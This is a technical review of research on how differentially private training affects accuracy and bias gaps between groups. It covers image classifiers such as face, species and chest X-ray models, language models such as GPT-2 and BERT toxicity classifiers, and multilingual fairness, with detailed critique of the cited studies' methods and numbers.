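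If a developer trains a model with DP at each of m settings and keeps the best one, the total guarantee can be as weak as mε. By this rule, the total ε for the 384 settings that Demelius and colleagues tried at ε = 5 would be 7,680 (384 × 4 × 5), because each example was used in four of the five training runs per setting. They acknowledge that their ε covers a single run and leaves out the search.

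Papernot and Steinke prove that choosing both the number of trials and each setting at random leads to far less privacy loss. With δ = 0, the total is 2ε or 3ε, depending on the distribution of the number of trials. They expect the privacy loss for DP-SGD to double or triple as well. But the search may be short. With the distribution that gives 2ε and an average of ten trials, there is a 27% chance of trying only one setting.

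Santana de Oliveira and colleagues did count the search for settings toward their total ε. They add an ε of 20 for cross-validation, 2 for choosing among settings and 5 for training the final model, for a total of 27. The 2 relies on the theorem about a random number of trials, but they also call their search exhaustive, so the true total may be higher. Even 27 is far above 10, the limit described as reasonable in Google's guide. They also trained an untuned private model with the full ε = 27 in one run, and it still did worse than the tuned model trained at ε = 5, which shows how much the settings matter.

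Actual leakage may be much smaller than these bounds. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks on the tuning of DP-SGD and found that, under the most realistic assumptions about the attacker, tuning leaked hardly more than a single run. They also proved a better bound for DP-SGD and constructed a different kind of selection problem in which the general bound is almost exact. Their simulations do not rule out that a cleverer attacker could learn more.

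### From small networks to pretrained models

The measures disagree because of how they are calculated, so the same disagreements arise with pretrained models. The warning about settings also applies to these models, because a study that reuses settings from non-private fine-tuning may attribute gaps between groups to privacy when better settings would narrow them.

The gaps would probably differ in size when fine-tuning a pretrained network. A small network trained on MNIST has to learn what an eight looks like from a few hundred images and noisy updates, whereas a pretrained network can already tell many shapes apart. But pretraining could also create gaps if some groups were rare in the pretraining data.

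The retest also doesn't show how much tuning can achieve. Demelius and colleagues tried no batch larger than 512, although private training often benefits from batches of thousands. Their tuned private model reached 91.9% on MNIST at ε = 5, while Knolle and colleagues reached 96.7% at ε = 0.5. The missing eights explain only part of this difference, because eights make up a tenth of the test images and a 36-point deficit on them lowers overall accuracy by less than four points. A wider search might have found better private models with smaller gaps.

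Pretrained models lose less average accuracy under DP, but a small group can still lose a lot. If overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point and one group makes up 5% of the test data, that group could have lost 10 points while everyone else lost nothing.

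## Group gaps in privately fine-tuned image models

An influential 2019 study found that private fine-tuning widened the gaps between groups in face and species classifiers, but Berrada and colleagues found no systematic widening in their chest X-ray models in 2023. Both teams started from convolutional networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, so pretraining alone cannot explain why their results differ. Group size and the quality of the private training probably explain more of the difference. An accurate private image model does not necessarily have wider gaps than a non-private one. However, the evidence for this comes mainly from large X-ray datasets, and groups with only a few hundred training images have often lost far more accuracy than other groups.

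### Faces and species

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) fine-tuned a ResNet18, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify faces as male or female. The training set had 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and they aimed for ε below 10. Private fine-tuning reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. Berrada and colleagues later reported the gap as about 12 percentage points. That estimate may be rough, because they also give 2.5 points for Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's MNIST experiment, for which the original paper reports 21.

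The test set had the same proportions as the training set, so only about 83 of its 5,000 images showed darker-skinned faces. One extra mistake lowers that group's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The two groups also came from different datasets, so the second dataset's style of photograph may have reduced the private model's accuracy, as well as darker skin.

In a second test, the team avoided the problem of mixed sources by using 60,000 faces from a single dataset. They trained models to predict age, then compared accuracy across 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups. Accuracy fell most for classes on which the non-private model already had relatively low accuracy.

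The species experiment fine-tuned Inception V3, a larger network also pretrained on ImageNet, to sort 60,000 nature photographs into eight broad classes. The largest class, birds, had 20,574 images, and the smallest, ray-finned fishes, had 1,119. At ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the non-private one on the large classes but did much worse on the small ones. The exception was reptiles, a relatively rare class on which both models did well.

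These were the paper's only networks with image pretraining. The tweet classifier started from pretrained word vectors, and the paper describes no pretraining for the MNIST digit classifier, which was trained on 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. At ε = 6.23, the digit classifier correctly classified 77% of eights and 98% of twos, compared with 97% and 99% without privacy. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on eights only to 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them. The gap was at least 20 points at every ε tested, and longer training did not close it.

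### Chest X-rays

Berrada and colleagues started their X-ray models from NFNet-F0, a 72-million-parameter network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. At ε = 8, private training lowered AUC only from 89.97% to 89.24% on CheXpert, and from 81.14% to 79.53% on MIMIC-CXR, a similar set of 377,000 chest X-rays.

For each group of patients, they subtracted the group's AUC from the AUC for all patients and averaged this disparity over 20 training runs. They grouped the MIMIC-CXR patients by age, sex, race and insurance, and by combinations of sex with age or race. CheXpert records only age and sex, and only for its official training set, so they held out about 22,000 of those images for testing and retrained the models. Private and non-private models had similar disparities on both datasets. The difference between private and non-private disparities varied more for small groups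 but averaged close to zero.

They also fitted a straight line that predicts the difference in disparity between private and non-private models from group size. On MIMIC-CXR the slope was positive, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.23 × 10⁻⁶. If the difference is the private model's disparity minus the non-private model's, as the wording suggests, privacy affected small groups slightly more favorably than large ones. If the subtraction runs the other way, it affected small groups slightly less favorably. The CheXpert interval, from −6.63 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.37 × 10⁻⁷, includes zero and so gives no evidence of a trend. The groups also overlap, since an older woman counts among older patients, women and older women, so the MIMIC-CXR trend may be less certain than its interval implies.

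One group can do worse even when the average disparity is near zero. Berrada and colleagues also report the largest disparity within each category. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest disparities were smaller in the private models than in the non-private ones for age and insurance, but larger for race and sex. On CheXpert, privacy reduced the largest disparities in both categories. Privacy therefore did not widen gaps on average, but it did for the worst-off race and sex groups on MIMIC-CXR.

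Stricter privacy had a modest effect on group disparities. As ε fell from 8 to 0.5, the largest disparities grew on MIMIC-CXR and grew or stayed about the same on CheXpert. Many individual groups showed no consistent increase.

In *Private, fair and accurate*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with ResNet9, a much smaller network. They pretrained it on MIMIC-CXR and fine-tuned it on 153,502 chest X-rays from a German university hospital. AUC was 89.7% without differential privacy, 87.4% at ε = 7.89 and 83.1% at ε = 0.29.

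The study's "statistical parity difference" is an accuracy gap, because it is calculated from correct predictions. Patients under 30 made up less than 3% of the training images, yet the model was most accurate on them, by 4.0 percentage points without differential privacy and 7.1 points at ε = 0.29. For patients aged 80 or over, accuracy was 2.7 points lower without privacy and 1.6 points lower at ε = 0.29. Men supplied two thirds of the images, but the model was less accurate on them than on women, by 0.3 points without privacy and 1.4 points at ε = 0.29.

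Very strict privacy widened some gaps, but in favour of smaller groups. The team suggests that young patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients cooperate better during imaging and have fewer other illnesses. The results for individual diagnoses also suggest that difficulty affects how much performance is lost. Across eight diagnoses, the loss of AUC at ε = 7.89 was almost uncorrelated with the number of positive examples (r = 0.06), but it tended to be larger for diagnoses that were already hard without privacy. Eight diagnoses are too few to be conclusive, and even the rarest had nearly 10,000 positive training images.

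Results were less reassuring on a smaller dataset of CT scans, where the same team trained a three-dimensional ResNet9 from scratch on 975 scans to detect pancreatic cancer. At ε = 8, AUC was 99.3%, compared with 99.7% without privacy. At ε = 0.29, accuracy was 9.5 points lower for the second-oldest quarter of patients than for the others, but at ε = 4.71 it was 1.5 points higher. Each quarter had only about 80 test patients, so chance may explain some of the change.

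### Accuracy, AUC and differences between runs

The main experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Private data | Network | Pretraining data | Private images | Batch size | ε | Measure of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (gender) | ResNet18 | ImageNet | 30,000 | 256 | below 10 | accuracy |
| Species | Inception V3 | ImageNet | 60,000 | 32 | 4.67 | accuracy |
| MIMIC-CXR | NFNet-F0 | ImageNet-21K | 259,000 | 4,096 | 8 | AUC |
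| CheXpert | NFNet-F0 | ImageNet-21K | 178,000 | 4,096 | 8 | AUC |
| German hospital X-rays | ResNet9 | MIMIC-CXR | 153,502 | 128 | 7.89 | accuracy and AUC |

The studies may conflict partly because they measure the gap differently. Gaps in accuracy and AUC can differ, a possibility that Demelius and colleagues set out to test. If privacy lowered one group's scores without changing their order, as in the lending example, a study that measured only AUC would miss any loss of accuracy. Berrada and colleagues chose AUC for their X-ray models because accuracy also depends on the decision threshold. Their results therefore do not rule out wider accuracy gaps. The German hospital study did measure accuracy and found mostly small changes, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole conflict.

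Lower overall accuracy could also widen gaps by itself. Berrada and colleagues tested this by training networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of images in every class. The private model reached 81% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 93% for the non-private one, and some classes lost more than others. They then stopped a non-private model early, at about 80% accuracy, and its accuracy on cats, the worst class, was similar to the private model's. The two models had the same architecture and training data and about the same overall accuracy, so this is good evidence that privacy added no further gap in this case.

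The private model may still have harmed some classes. A developer choosing between the two finished models gets a wider gap with the private one, whatever the cause. The matched comparison matters mainly because it suggests a remedy. If lower accuracy causes the wider gap, a better pretrained model should narrow it. The X-ray models fit this explanation, since they lost less than two points of AUC at ε = 8.

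Some reported gaps may also be due to chance in a single training run. Berrada and colleagues trained 50 CIFAR-10 models at each ε. At ε = 8, overall accuracy stayed between 77% and 81%, but accuracy on individual classes varied so much between runs that it was unclear which class was worst. In some runs, about 82% of the images labelled as cats were cats, but the model recognised only 45% of the cats. Cats and dogs are easily confused, and models that predicted too few cats tended to predict too many dogs. Class accuracy varied much less among non-private models whose training was stopped at the same overall accuracy. Averaging the private model's parameters over recent training steps removed much of the variation.

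Even with averaging, the order of the classes by difficulty depended on ε. Deer were harder to classify than dogs at ε below 4, but dogs were harder above that. A developer who identifies the worst-off group at one privacy level may therefore help the wrong group at another.

### Batch size and tuning

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the species model on batches of 32 because larger ones did not fit in their GPU's memory. With a noise multiplier of 0.6, the noise on each coordinate of the average gradient had a standard deviation of about 0.019 times the clipping threshold. For the MIMIC-CXR model, with a noise multiplier of 0.85 and batches of 4,096, it was about 0.0002 times the threshold.

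The species model trained for about 56,000 steps, compared with 3,000 for the X-ray model. Noise partly cancels out over many steps, so it grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the clipped gradients can add up in proportion to that number. Even so, the total noise relative to what the gradients could contribute was about 20 times as large in the species model. The X-ray model's larger dataset and looser ε account for part of that difference.

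The species model also had little tuning. Each private pass through the data took 3.5 hours, so the team tried several settings briefly and completed training with only one. The model stopped improving early, and further training reduced its accuracy. Berrada and colleagues tuned the noise multiplier on some datasets and used large batches and parameter averaging throughout. They found that the clipping threshold mattered little unless it was too large.

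Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger batches narrowed the gap on MNIST. But they kept the noise multiplier fixed, so ε rose with the batch size, and weaker privacy may have produced some or all of the improvement. The German hospital study also shows that small batches need not cause large gaps, since its private model trained on batches of 128 on average. Demelius and colleagues found that tuning often failed to narrow gaps in small networks. Repeating the face experiment at the same ε with batches of several thousand would test the effect of batch size more directly.

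### How small a group can be

Group size has better experimental support, because Berrada and colleagues varied it while keeping the network, the method and ε the same. They removed some of the cat images from the CIFAR-10 training set and compared private and non-private models at equal overall accuracy. With half or a quarter of the cat images left, the private model did about as well on cats as the non-private one. With a tenth left, roughly 500 images, the private model never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was about 75%.

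They repeated the experiment with cars, which are easier to recognise. With half or a quarter of the car images, the private model again did about as well as a non-private model of the same overall accuracy, but with a tenth it did much worse. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov got much the same result with 500 images of the digit eight, so the two teams agree about very small classes despite their different conclusions about privacy in general. In the MNIST experiments, the private model could not learn a class with only 50 images at any ε below 10.

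Rare classes are harder for a model than rare groups of people, however. A model can learn what a cat looks like only from photographs of cats, but when it diagnoses pneumonia in patients under 30, it can use what it learned from X-rays of older patients, provided the disease looks similar in both. This may be one reason why models performed well on the youngest patients in the German hospital data, with 4,279 training images, but badly on ray-finned fishes, with about 1,100.

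The first face experiment is the closest test of a small group of people in a pretrained model. Its 500 darker-skinned faces shared their labels with 29,500 others, yet the private model still lost more accuracy on them. The result deserves weight despite the small test set and mixed sources, because the 72-group experiment had a similar result. Berrada and colleagues caution that a group may need some minimum size before a private model can perform as well on it as a non-private one. That minimum probably depends on ε and on how much the group has in common with the rest of the data.

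### Pretraining on similar images

A network that has learned to read X-rays should need to learn less from the private data, so it might lose less performance on small groups. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues tested this with ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026). They fine-tuned it on five chest X-ray datasets from five starting points: random parameters, ImageNet pretraining, DINOv3 (pretrained on 1.7 billion unlabeled web images), and MIMIC-CXR pretraining with and without DP.

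The table gives averages over the five datasets. The age gap is the difference in AUC, in percentage points, between the best and worst of three age bands. The worst group is whichever of the three age bands and two sexes scores lowest.

| Starting point | AUC, non-private | AUC, ε ≤ 1 | Age gap, non-private | Age gap, ε ≤ 1 | Worst group's AUC, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9% | 52.1% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 49.8% |
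| ImageNet | 84.6% | 66.8% | 6.6 | 6.2 | 61.3% |
| DINOv3 | 85.7% | 73.2% | 5.0 | 6.2 | 66.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 87.1% | 82.1% | 3.9 | 4.4 | 78.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR, private | 84.4% | 77.2% | 6.1 | 7.2 | 69.7% |

The private model that started from random parameters has the smallest age gap, but it does little better than guessing for any group. The gap is also narrower with the ImageNet start, but every group's AUC fell a great deal. The worst group's AUC is more informative than the gap. With the non-private MIMIC-CXR start, private training lowered the worst group's AUC by 5.9 points and the AUC across all patients by 5.1. With the DINOv3 start, it lowered them by 15.6 and 12.5 points.

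Pretraining on X-rays was therefore associated with smaller and more even losses than DINOv3 pretraining, but the models differed in more than their pretraining images. Both models pretrained on MIMIC-CXR were privately fine-tuned at half the learning rate of the others. They also kept an output layer already trained on the same five findings, while the ImageNet and DINOv3 models needed new output layers.

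The ImageNet results probably also understate what pretraining on ordinary photographs can achieve. On CheXpert, privacy at ε ≤ 1 lowered the AUC of the ImageNet-based model by 14.6 points. Berrada and colleagues' model lost only 3.6 points at ε = 1, though they used a different network, more pretraining photographs and a different test set. The ConvNeXt models that started from ImageNet reached their best validation score after they had used 99% of the privacy budget on average, which suggests that they were still improving when training ended. Pretraining on images similar to the private data may help, but Berrada and colleagues' results show that it is not necessary for keeping group gaps small.

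The two models pretrained on MIMIC-CXR allow a closer comparison because they share the same images, labels, architecture and fine-tuning learning rate, but only one was pretrained with DP, at ε = 7.93. When the team fine-tuned both without DP, the age gap was 6.1 points for the privately pretrained model and 3.9 points for the other. Private pretraining thus seems to have widened the gap by 2.2 points, more than the 0.5 to 1.1 points that private fine-tuning added for either model. A hospital that fine-tunes a model without DP could still inherit a wider gap from private pretraining. The team reports no error bars for the age gaps, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

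These models are also an exception to the usual finding that DP worsens calibration. When fine-tuning started from weights trained without privacy on MIMIC-CXR, ECE fell from 17.2% without privacy to 8.4% at ε ≤ 1. The training loss gave extra weight to positive examples of rare findings, which inflates the predicted probabilities. Clipping probably undid some of that inflation by shrinking the gradients of those examples.

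Evidence on other patient groups and newer models is limited. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could not compare patients by race in their 2026 study because their curated datasets do not record it. They also cite a review of 74 medical studies, which found that few examined groups under DP and several of those reported wider gaps. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) examines fairness and privacy in chest X-ray foundation models, large pretrained networks meant for many tasks. However, its experiments train small classifiers on frozen features without DP, so they do not show whether the results would hold under private training. The experiments discussed above use only convolutional networks, so they do not show whether privately fine-tuned vision transformers behave the same way.

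## Bias in privately trained language models

A privately fine-tuned language model can end up more biased than a non-private one, either because private training added bias that the pretrained model did not have or because it left in place bias that ordinary fine-tuning would have reduced. Experiments with GPT-2 models support the second explanation better than the first. In text classifiers, private training has widened some gaps between groups and narrowed others.

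### Added bias and retained bias

Pretrained language models pick up stereotypes from their training text, for example that nurses are women. Suppose a measure of bias is b₀ in the pretrained model, b_N after non-private fine-tuning and b_P after private fine-tuning. The difference that privacy makes is then

b_P − b_N = (b_P − b₀) + (b₀ − b_N).

The first bracket is added bias, which private fine-tuning introduced. The second is retained bias, which non-private fine-tuning would have removed. A private model that learned almost nothing would have a first bracket close to zero and would keep the pretrained model's bias. It would look biased next to a non-private model fine-tuned on less stereotyped text, and fair next to one fine-tuned on more stereotyped text.

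The two kinds of bias need different remedies. Better private training should reduce retained bias, because the model learns more from the new data. Reducing added bias may require changing the private training method or the data. Researchers cannot distinguish the two kinds by comparing only the private and non-private models.

### GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia

The most detailed experiment also includes the pretrained model. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had it complete 468 pairs of prompts that differed only in a gendered word, such as "The woman should work as a" and "The man should work as a". An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each completion.

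For race and religion, they used StereoSet, a set of sentences that come in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions. They measured how often the model gave the stereotypical version the higher probability. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

| Model | Toxicity, male prompts | Toxicity, female prompts | Gap | Stereotype preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 60.2% |
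| Non-private | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 57.3% |
| Private, ε = 3 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 60.1% |
| Private, ε = 10 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.079 | 58.4% |
| Private, ε = 20 | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 58.2% |

The stereotype results are consistent with models retaining bias they had before fine-tuning. Non-private fine-tuning lowered the preference for stereotypes by three percentage points, while private fine-tuning at ε = 3 left it almost unchanged. With less noise, at ε = 10 and ε = 20, the private models achieved about three fifths and two thirds of the non-private improvement. This pattern would be expected if privacy mainly limits how much the model learns from Wikipedia.

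The effect is small, however. The percentages match counts out of 1,041 sentence pairs, which would mean the original model preferred the stereotype in 627 pairs, the ε = 3 model in 626 and the non-private model in 596. Srivastava and colleagues left this measure out of their main comparison because it differed so little between models. They saw a similar trend on StereoSet with GPT-2 itself, fine-tuned on a smaller set of Wikipedia articles.

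The toxicity results look more like added bias. At ε = 3, the gap is 0.036 wider than in the non-private model, and retained bias accounts for only 0.002 of that. Completions of female prompts also became more toxic than they were before fine-tuning, which a failure to learn cannot explain alone.

But the gap grows as privacy weakens, from 0.052 at ε = 3 to 0.087 at ε = 20. Weaker privacy means less noise, so if noise caused the bias, the gap should shrink. Clipping may explain the increase, because the threshold was 0.1 at every ε, and with less noise the model can move further in the direction of the clipped gradients. The increase could also be due to chance, since the paper does not report how much the gap varies between runs. Srivastava and colleagues describe a general decline in bias at higher ε, with occasional spikes, but their toxicity averages show the opposite trend.

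The size of the gap also depends on how toxic the completions are overall. Wikipedia is mostly inoffensive, and non-private fine-tuning cut toxicity by about three quarters for male prompts and three fifths for female ones. Completions of female prompts were 1.9 times as toxic as those of male prompts in the non-private model and 1.8 times as toxic in the ε = 3 model, so by this measure privacy at ε = 3 did not widen the gap. The ratios were higher at ε = 10 (2.5) and ε = 20 (2.1).

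Srivastava and colleagues report that DP raised bias on all six of their gender measures, which include differences in sentiment, occupations mentioned and next-word probabilities. Some of these measures can rise without any consistent slant against women. The toxicity measure, for example, averages the *absolute* difference between the two completions in each pair. It would be above zero even for a model whose completions were erratic but equally toxic for men and women on average, and it would rise as they became more erratic. The private models did produce nonsensical words in long completions.

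Poor training settings probably contributed to that. Every model was trained with the same learning rate, for three passes through the data, and with a batch size of only 16, which Li and colleagues had found works badly under DP. The private models had a perplexity of about 30 to 35, compared with about 20 for the non-private one. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per token, so lower is better. Private models trained on batches of several thousand might have learned more from Wikipedia and shown less of either kind of bias.

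### The gradient explanation

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the bias to clipping, which removes more from long gradients than from short ones. They argue that text that goes against stereotypes is rarer and so produces longer gradients. To test this, they fine-tuned on the smaller WikiText-2 dataset and compared validation sentences containing at least five female words with those containing at least five male words. The female group had longer gradients and higher perplexity even without DP, and DP widened the difference in gradient length.

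The evidence is suggestive, but the two groups of sentences may differ in subject as well as gender. A further experiment reduced that problem by changing male words to female ones in one half of the text and female words to male ones in the other. These are the results after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Gradient length, female half ÷ male half | Perplexity, female half | Perplexity, male half | Toxicity bias |
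|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 1.012 | 37.0 | 37.6 | 0.027 |
| Private, ε = 50 | 1.019 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 0.098 |
| Private, ε = 50, with swapped sentences added | 1.008 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 0.065 |

Privacy increased the difference in gradient length from 1.2% to 1.9%, which seems too little to explain why the toxicity bias more than tripled. Unequal gradients also cannot be the whole explanation because the third model's gradients were more equal than the non-private model's, yet its toxicity bias was more than twice as high. Longer gradients do not reliably mean that the model has learned a kind of text less well either, since perplexity was slightly lower on the half with the longer gradients.

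### Adding sentences with the gendered words swapped

The third model used counterfactual data augmentation, the remedy that Srivastava and colleagues propose. For a sentence such as "He works as a doctor", a developer adds a copy that reads "She works as a doctor". The word "doctor" then appears equally often with each pronoun, so the fine-tuning data no longer link the job to a gender. Augmentation changes the data without changing DP-SGD, unlike methods that give extra weight to the worst-off group during training.

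The team used a list of 124 word pairs and augmented 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data. Augmentation reduced bias in private and non-private models without much effect on perplexity. The more data the team augmented, the less bias DP added, with correlations of −0.97 for the balance of male and female words, −0.73 for occupations, −0.71 for toxicity and −0.28 for sentiment. Each correlation rests on only five points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the correlation for the balance of male and female words does.

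Swapping words can weaken the privacy guarantee, which the paper does not discuss. If a private message and its swapped copy both enter the training data, removing the message means removing two examples. A guarantee of (ε, δ) for one example implies only (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for two. With ε = 3, the message would have a guarantee of ε = 6 and a δ about 21 times as large. A developer can avoid this by averaging the gradients of the two versions and clipping the average as a single example's gradient.

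The method is also crude. Its word list pairs "tutors" with "governesses" and "governor" with "matron", so some swaps change a sentence's meaning. Srivastava and colleagues note that gender is a convenient case because pronouns and names signal it and are easy to swap. Swaps for other social groups are harder to create, and the researchers did not test the remedy on race or religion.

### A private model that barely changed

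Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023), in *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, reached the opposite conclusion, that DP has a negligible effect on bias in language models. They fine-tuned the medium-sized GPT-2 on 3.6 million sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of free books by unpublished authors, using low-rank adapters with 393,000 trainable parameters. They also tried to reduce bias by augmenting the training data with swapped words and by raising the dropout rate, testing each method with and without DP.

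They used three measures of bias. SEAT tests whether the model represents male words as closer to careers or science, and female words as closer to family or art. A score of zero means no association. StereoSet works as before. BEC-Pro compares sentences such as "This man is a carpenter" and "This woman is a carpenter" and measures how often the model assigns the male version a higher probability, so 50% is neutral.

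| Model | SEAT | StereoSet | BEC-Pro | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.101 | 66.2% | 43.7% | not reported |
| Non-private | 0.177 | 66.5% | 59.1% | 17.8 |
| Non-private, swapped words | 0.256 | 66.2% | 55.1% | 18.0 |
| Non-private, more dropout | 0.226 | 66.9% | 66.6% | 18.1 |
| Private | 0.101 | 66.2% | 43.6% | 91.2 |
| Private, swapped words | 0.101 | 66.1% | 43.7% | 34.4 |
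| Private, more dropout | 0.101 | 66.2% | 43.7% | 91.2 |

The private models score almost the same as the pretrained model on all three measures, which suggests that they hardly learned anything. The training settings alone could explain this, even without the noise added for privacy. Private and non-private runs used the same low learning rate of 0.00001 and the same number of passes over the data, but the private batches were 16 times as large, so the private models took a sixteenth as many steps. The paper does not state ε, so readers cannot tell how much the noise contributed.

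The private model therefore looked fairer because it retained its original bias. Non-private fine-tuning on the books moved the BEC-Pro score from 6.3 points below neutral to 9.1 points above, while the private model stayed 6.4 points below. On Wikipedia, where non-private fine-tuning reduced stereotypes, retaining the original bias made the private model look more biased.

BEC-Pro's overall score can miss bias because the benchmark covers equal numbers of mostly male, mostly female and balanced occupations. A model that always chose men for the first group and women for the second, and split the third evenly, would get a perfect score of 50% while following every stereotype.

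Matzken and colleagues give a reason to expect that DP won't reinforce stereotypes. In a classifier, a minority group may have few examples, which produce large gradients. But stereotypes are common in text and the pretrained model has already learned them, so they should not produce unusually large gradients. This seems right, but it doesn't address text that contradicts stereotypes, which is what concerns Srivastava and colleagues. An experiment in which the private model barely changed cannot settle the disagreement.

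For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about combining DP with methods that reduce bias. Swapping words in the training data has no effect if the model does not learn from that data. Matzken and colleagues also report that this combination leaked the least, as measured by an attack that tries to identify training examples. The attack correctly identified 2.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for DP alone and 6.0% for the non-private model. But they allowed the attack a false alarm rate of up to 10%, and guessing at that rate would identify 10% of the training examples. The attack did worse than guessing on all three models, so its results cannot show which one leaks least.

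### Classifiers of toxic comments

Text classifiers can be unfair more directly, by making more mistakes on text about some groups than others. Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, using BERT and two datasets of online comments. The Jigsaw Unintended Bias dataset had 216,501 training comments labelled toxic or not, and a hate speech dataset from UC Berkeley had 26,994. They fine-tuned only BERT's last layers, which hold 7.6 million of its 109 million parameters, at five privacy budgets from 0.5 to 9, and averaged the results over three runs.

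They looked at comments that mention men, women, transgender people, white people, Black people or Asian people. For each group they computed three versions of AUC:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic with harmless comments about the group.
- BPSN compares toxic comments about anyone else with harmless comments about the group. It falls when the model wrongly treats a mention of the group as a sign of toxicity.
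- BNSP compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments about anyone else. It falls when the model overlooks abuse of the group.

At ε = 0.5, all three measures were lower than without DP for every group on both datasets. Islam and colleagues conclude that DP makes the model more biased. However, overall AUC also fell, from 0.946 to 0.872 on Jigsaw and from 0.855 to 0.790 on the Berkeley data. If every group had lost the same amount, this method would still count the loss as bias against all of them, even though the gaps between groups had not changed.

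The group scores did not fall especially far compared with overall AUC. Of the 36 group scores (six groups, three measures and two datasets), 16 fell by more than overall AUC and 20 by less. Some of the larger losses could still matter. On Jigsaw, BPSN for comments about Black people fell by 0.098, compared with 0.074 for overall AUC. A moderator using the private model would therefore see more harmless comments about Black people ranked above toxic ones.

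The differences between groups test disparate impact more directly. The table gives the gap in subgroup AUC between pairs of groups.

| Groups compared | Jigsaw, non-private | Jigsaw, ε = 0.5 | Berkeley, non-private | Berkeley, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Men and transgender people | 0.098 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.103 |
| Women and transgender people | 0.101 | 0.030 | 0.065 | 0.099 |
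| White and Black people | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.085 |
| White and Asian people | 0.089 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.028 |

Each of these five gaps widened on one dataset and narrowed on the other. The published figures imply, however, that the gap between Black and Asian people widened on both, from about 0.08 to 0.14 on Jigsaw and from about 0.03 to 0.06 on the Berkeley data. Private training changes how well the classifier works for one group relative to another, but a developer could not predict from one dataset which groups would fare worse on another.

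Group size does not explain the pattern on Jigsaw either. Subgroup AUC fell by 0.097 for men, who appear in 6,562 training comments, and by only 0.008 for transgender people, who appear in 445. The second figure is very uncertain because the test set contains just 26 toxic comments about transgender people.

Measures that depend on a decision threshold gave different results again. Equalized odds improved for most groups at ε = 0.5 because the private models detected fewer toxic comments across all groups, which made the groups' detection rates more similar. On the Berkeley data, the share of toxic comments detected fell from 62% to 37%. Islam and colleagues rightly do not count the improvement in equalized odds as greater fairness.

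As in the Wikipedia experiment, the private and non-private models used the same learning rate and the same small batch size, here 64. Even at ε = 9, DP lowered overall AUC by 0.026 on Jigsaw and 0.042 on the Berkeley data. Better settings might have reduced these losses and, as a result, some of the changes in the gaps.

### Differences between languages

A multilingual model can also favour speakers of some languages over others. In *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, Rust and Søgaard (2023) call a model linguistically fair if its loss is the same in every language. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages, to label parts of speech and to predict whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained on seven languages and tested on seven others. The table gives the average test accuracy and the gap in percentage points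 between the best and worst languages.

| Task | Accuracy, non-private | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Gap, non-private | Gap, ε = 8 | Gap, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 82.7% | 80.2% | 68.9% | 30.3 | 29.3 | 24.8 |
| Sentence inference | 67.8% | 56.1% | 36.1% | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell in every language, but the gaps shrank because the languages with the highest accuracy lost more than those with the lowest. At ε = 1, the inference model was barely better than guessing among three answers, so its accuracy was almost equally poor in all seven languages.

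The results at ε = 8 are more useful, because the part-of-speech model still worked well. The gap between the best and worst languages hardly changed, although Hindi lost 4.6 points of accuracy and Indonesian lost 0.1. Languages that were rare in pretraining did not necessarily lose the most. On the inference task, Swahili lost 9.3 points and Russian lost 12.6, although Swahili was by far the rarest of the test languages in pretraining and Russian was the most common.

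These experiments did not test how private training affects a language that is rare in the *private* data. Rust and Søgaard trained on the same number of sentences in each of seven languages and tested on other languages. A company that fine-tunes on customer messages, most of them in English and a few in Swahili, is in a situation closer to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, in which only 500 of the training images were of darker-skinned faces.

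Rust and Søgaard also offer a proof that privacy and linguistic fairness are compatible. They imagine a model that is trained on the same sentences in several languages and represents each sentence and its translations identically. Such a model must perform equally well in every language. They argue that it is also private, because nobody could tell from its representations which language a sentence came from.

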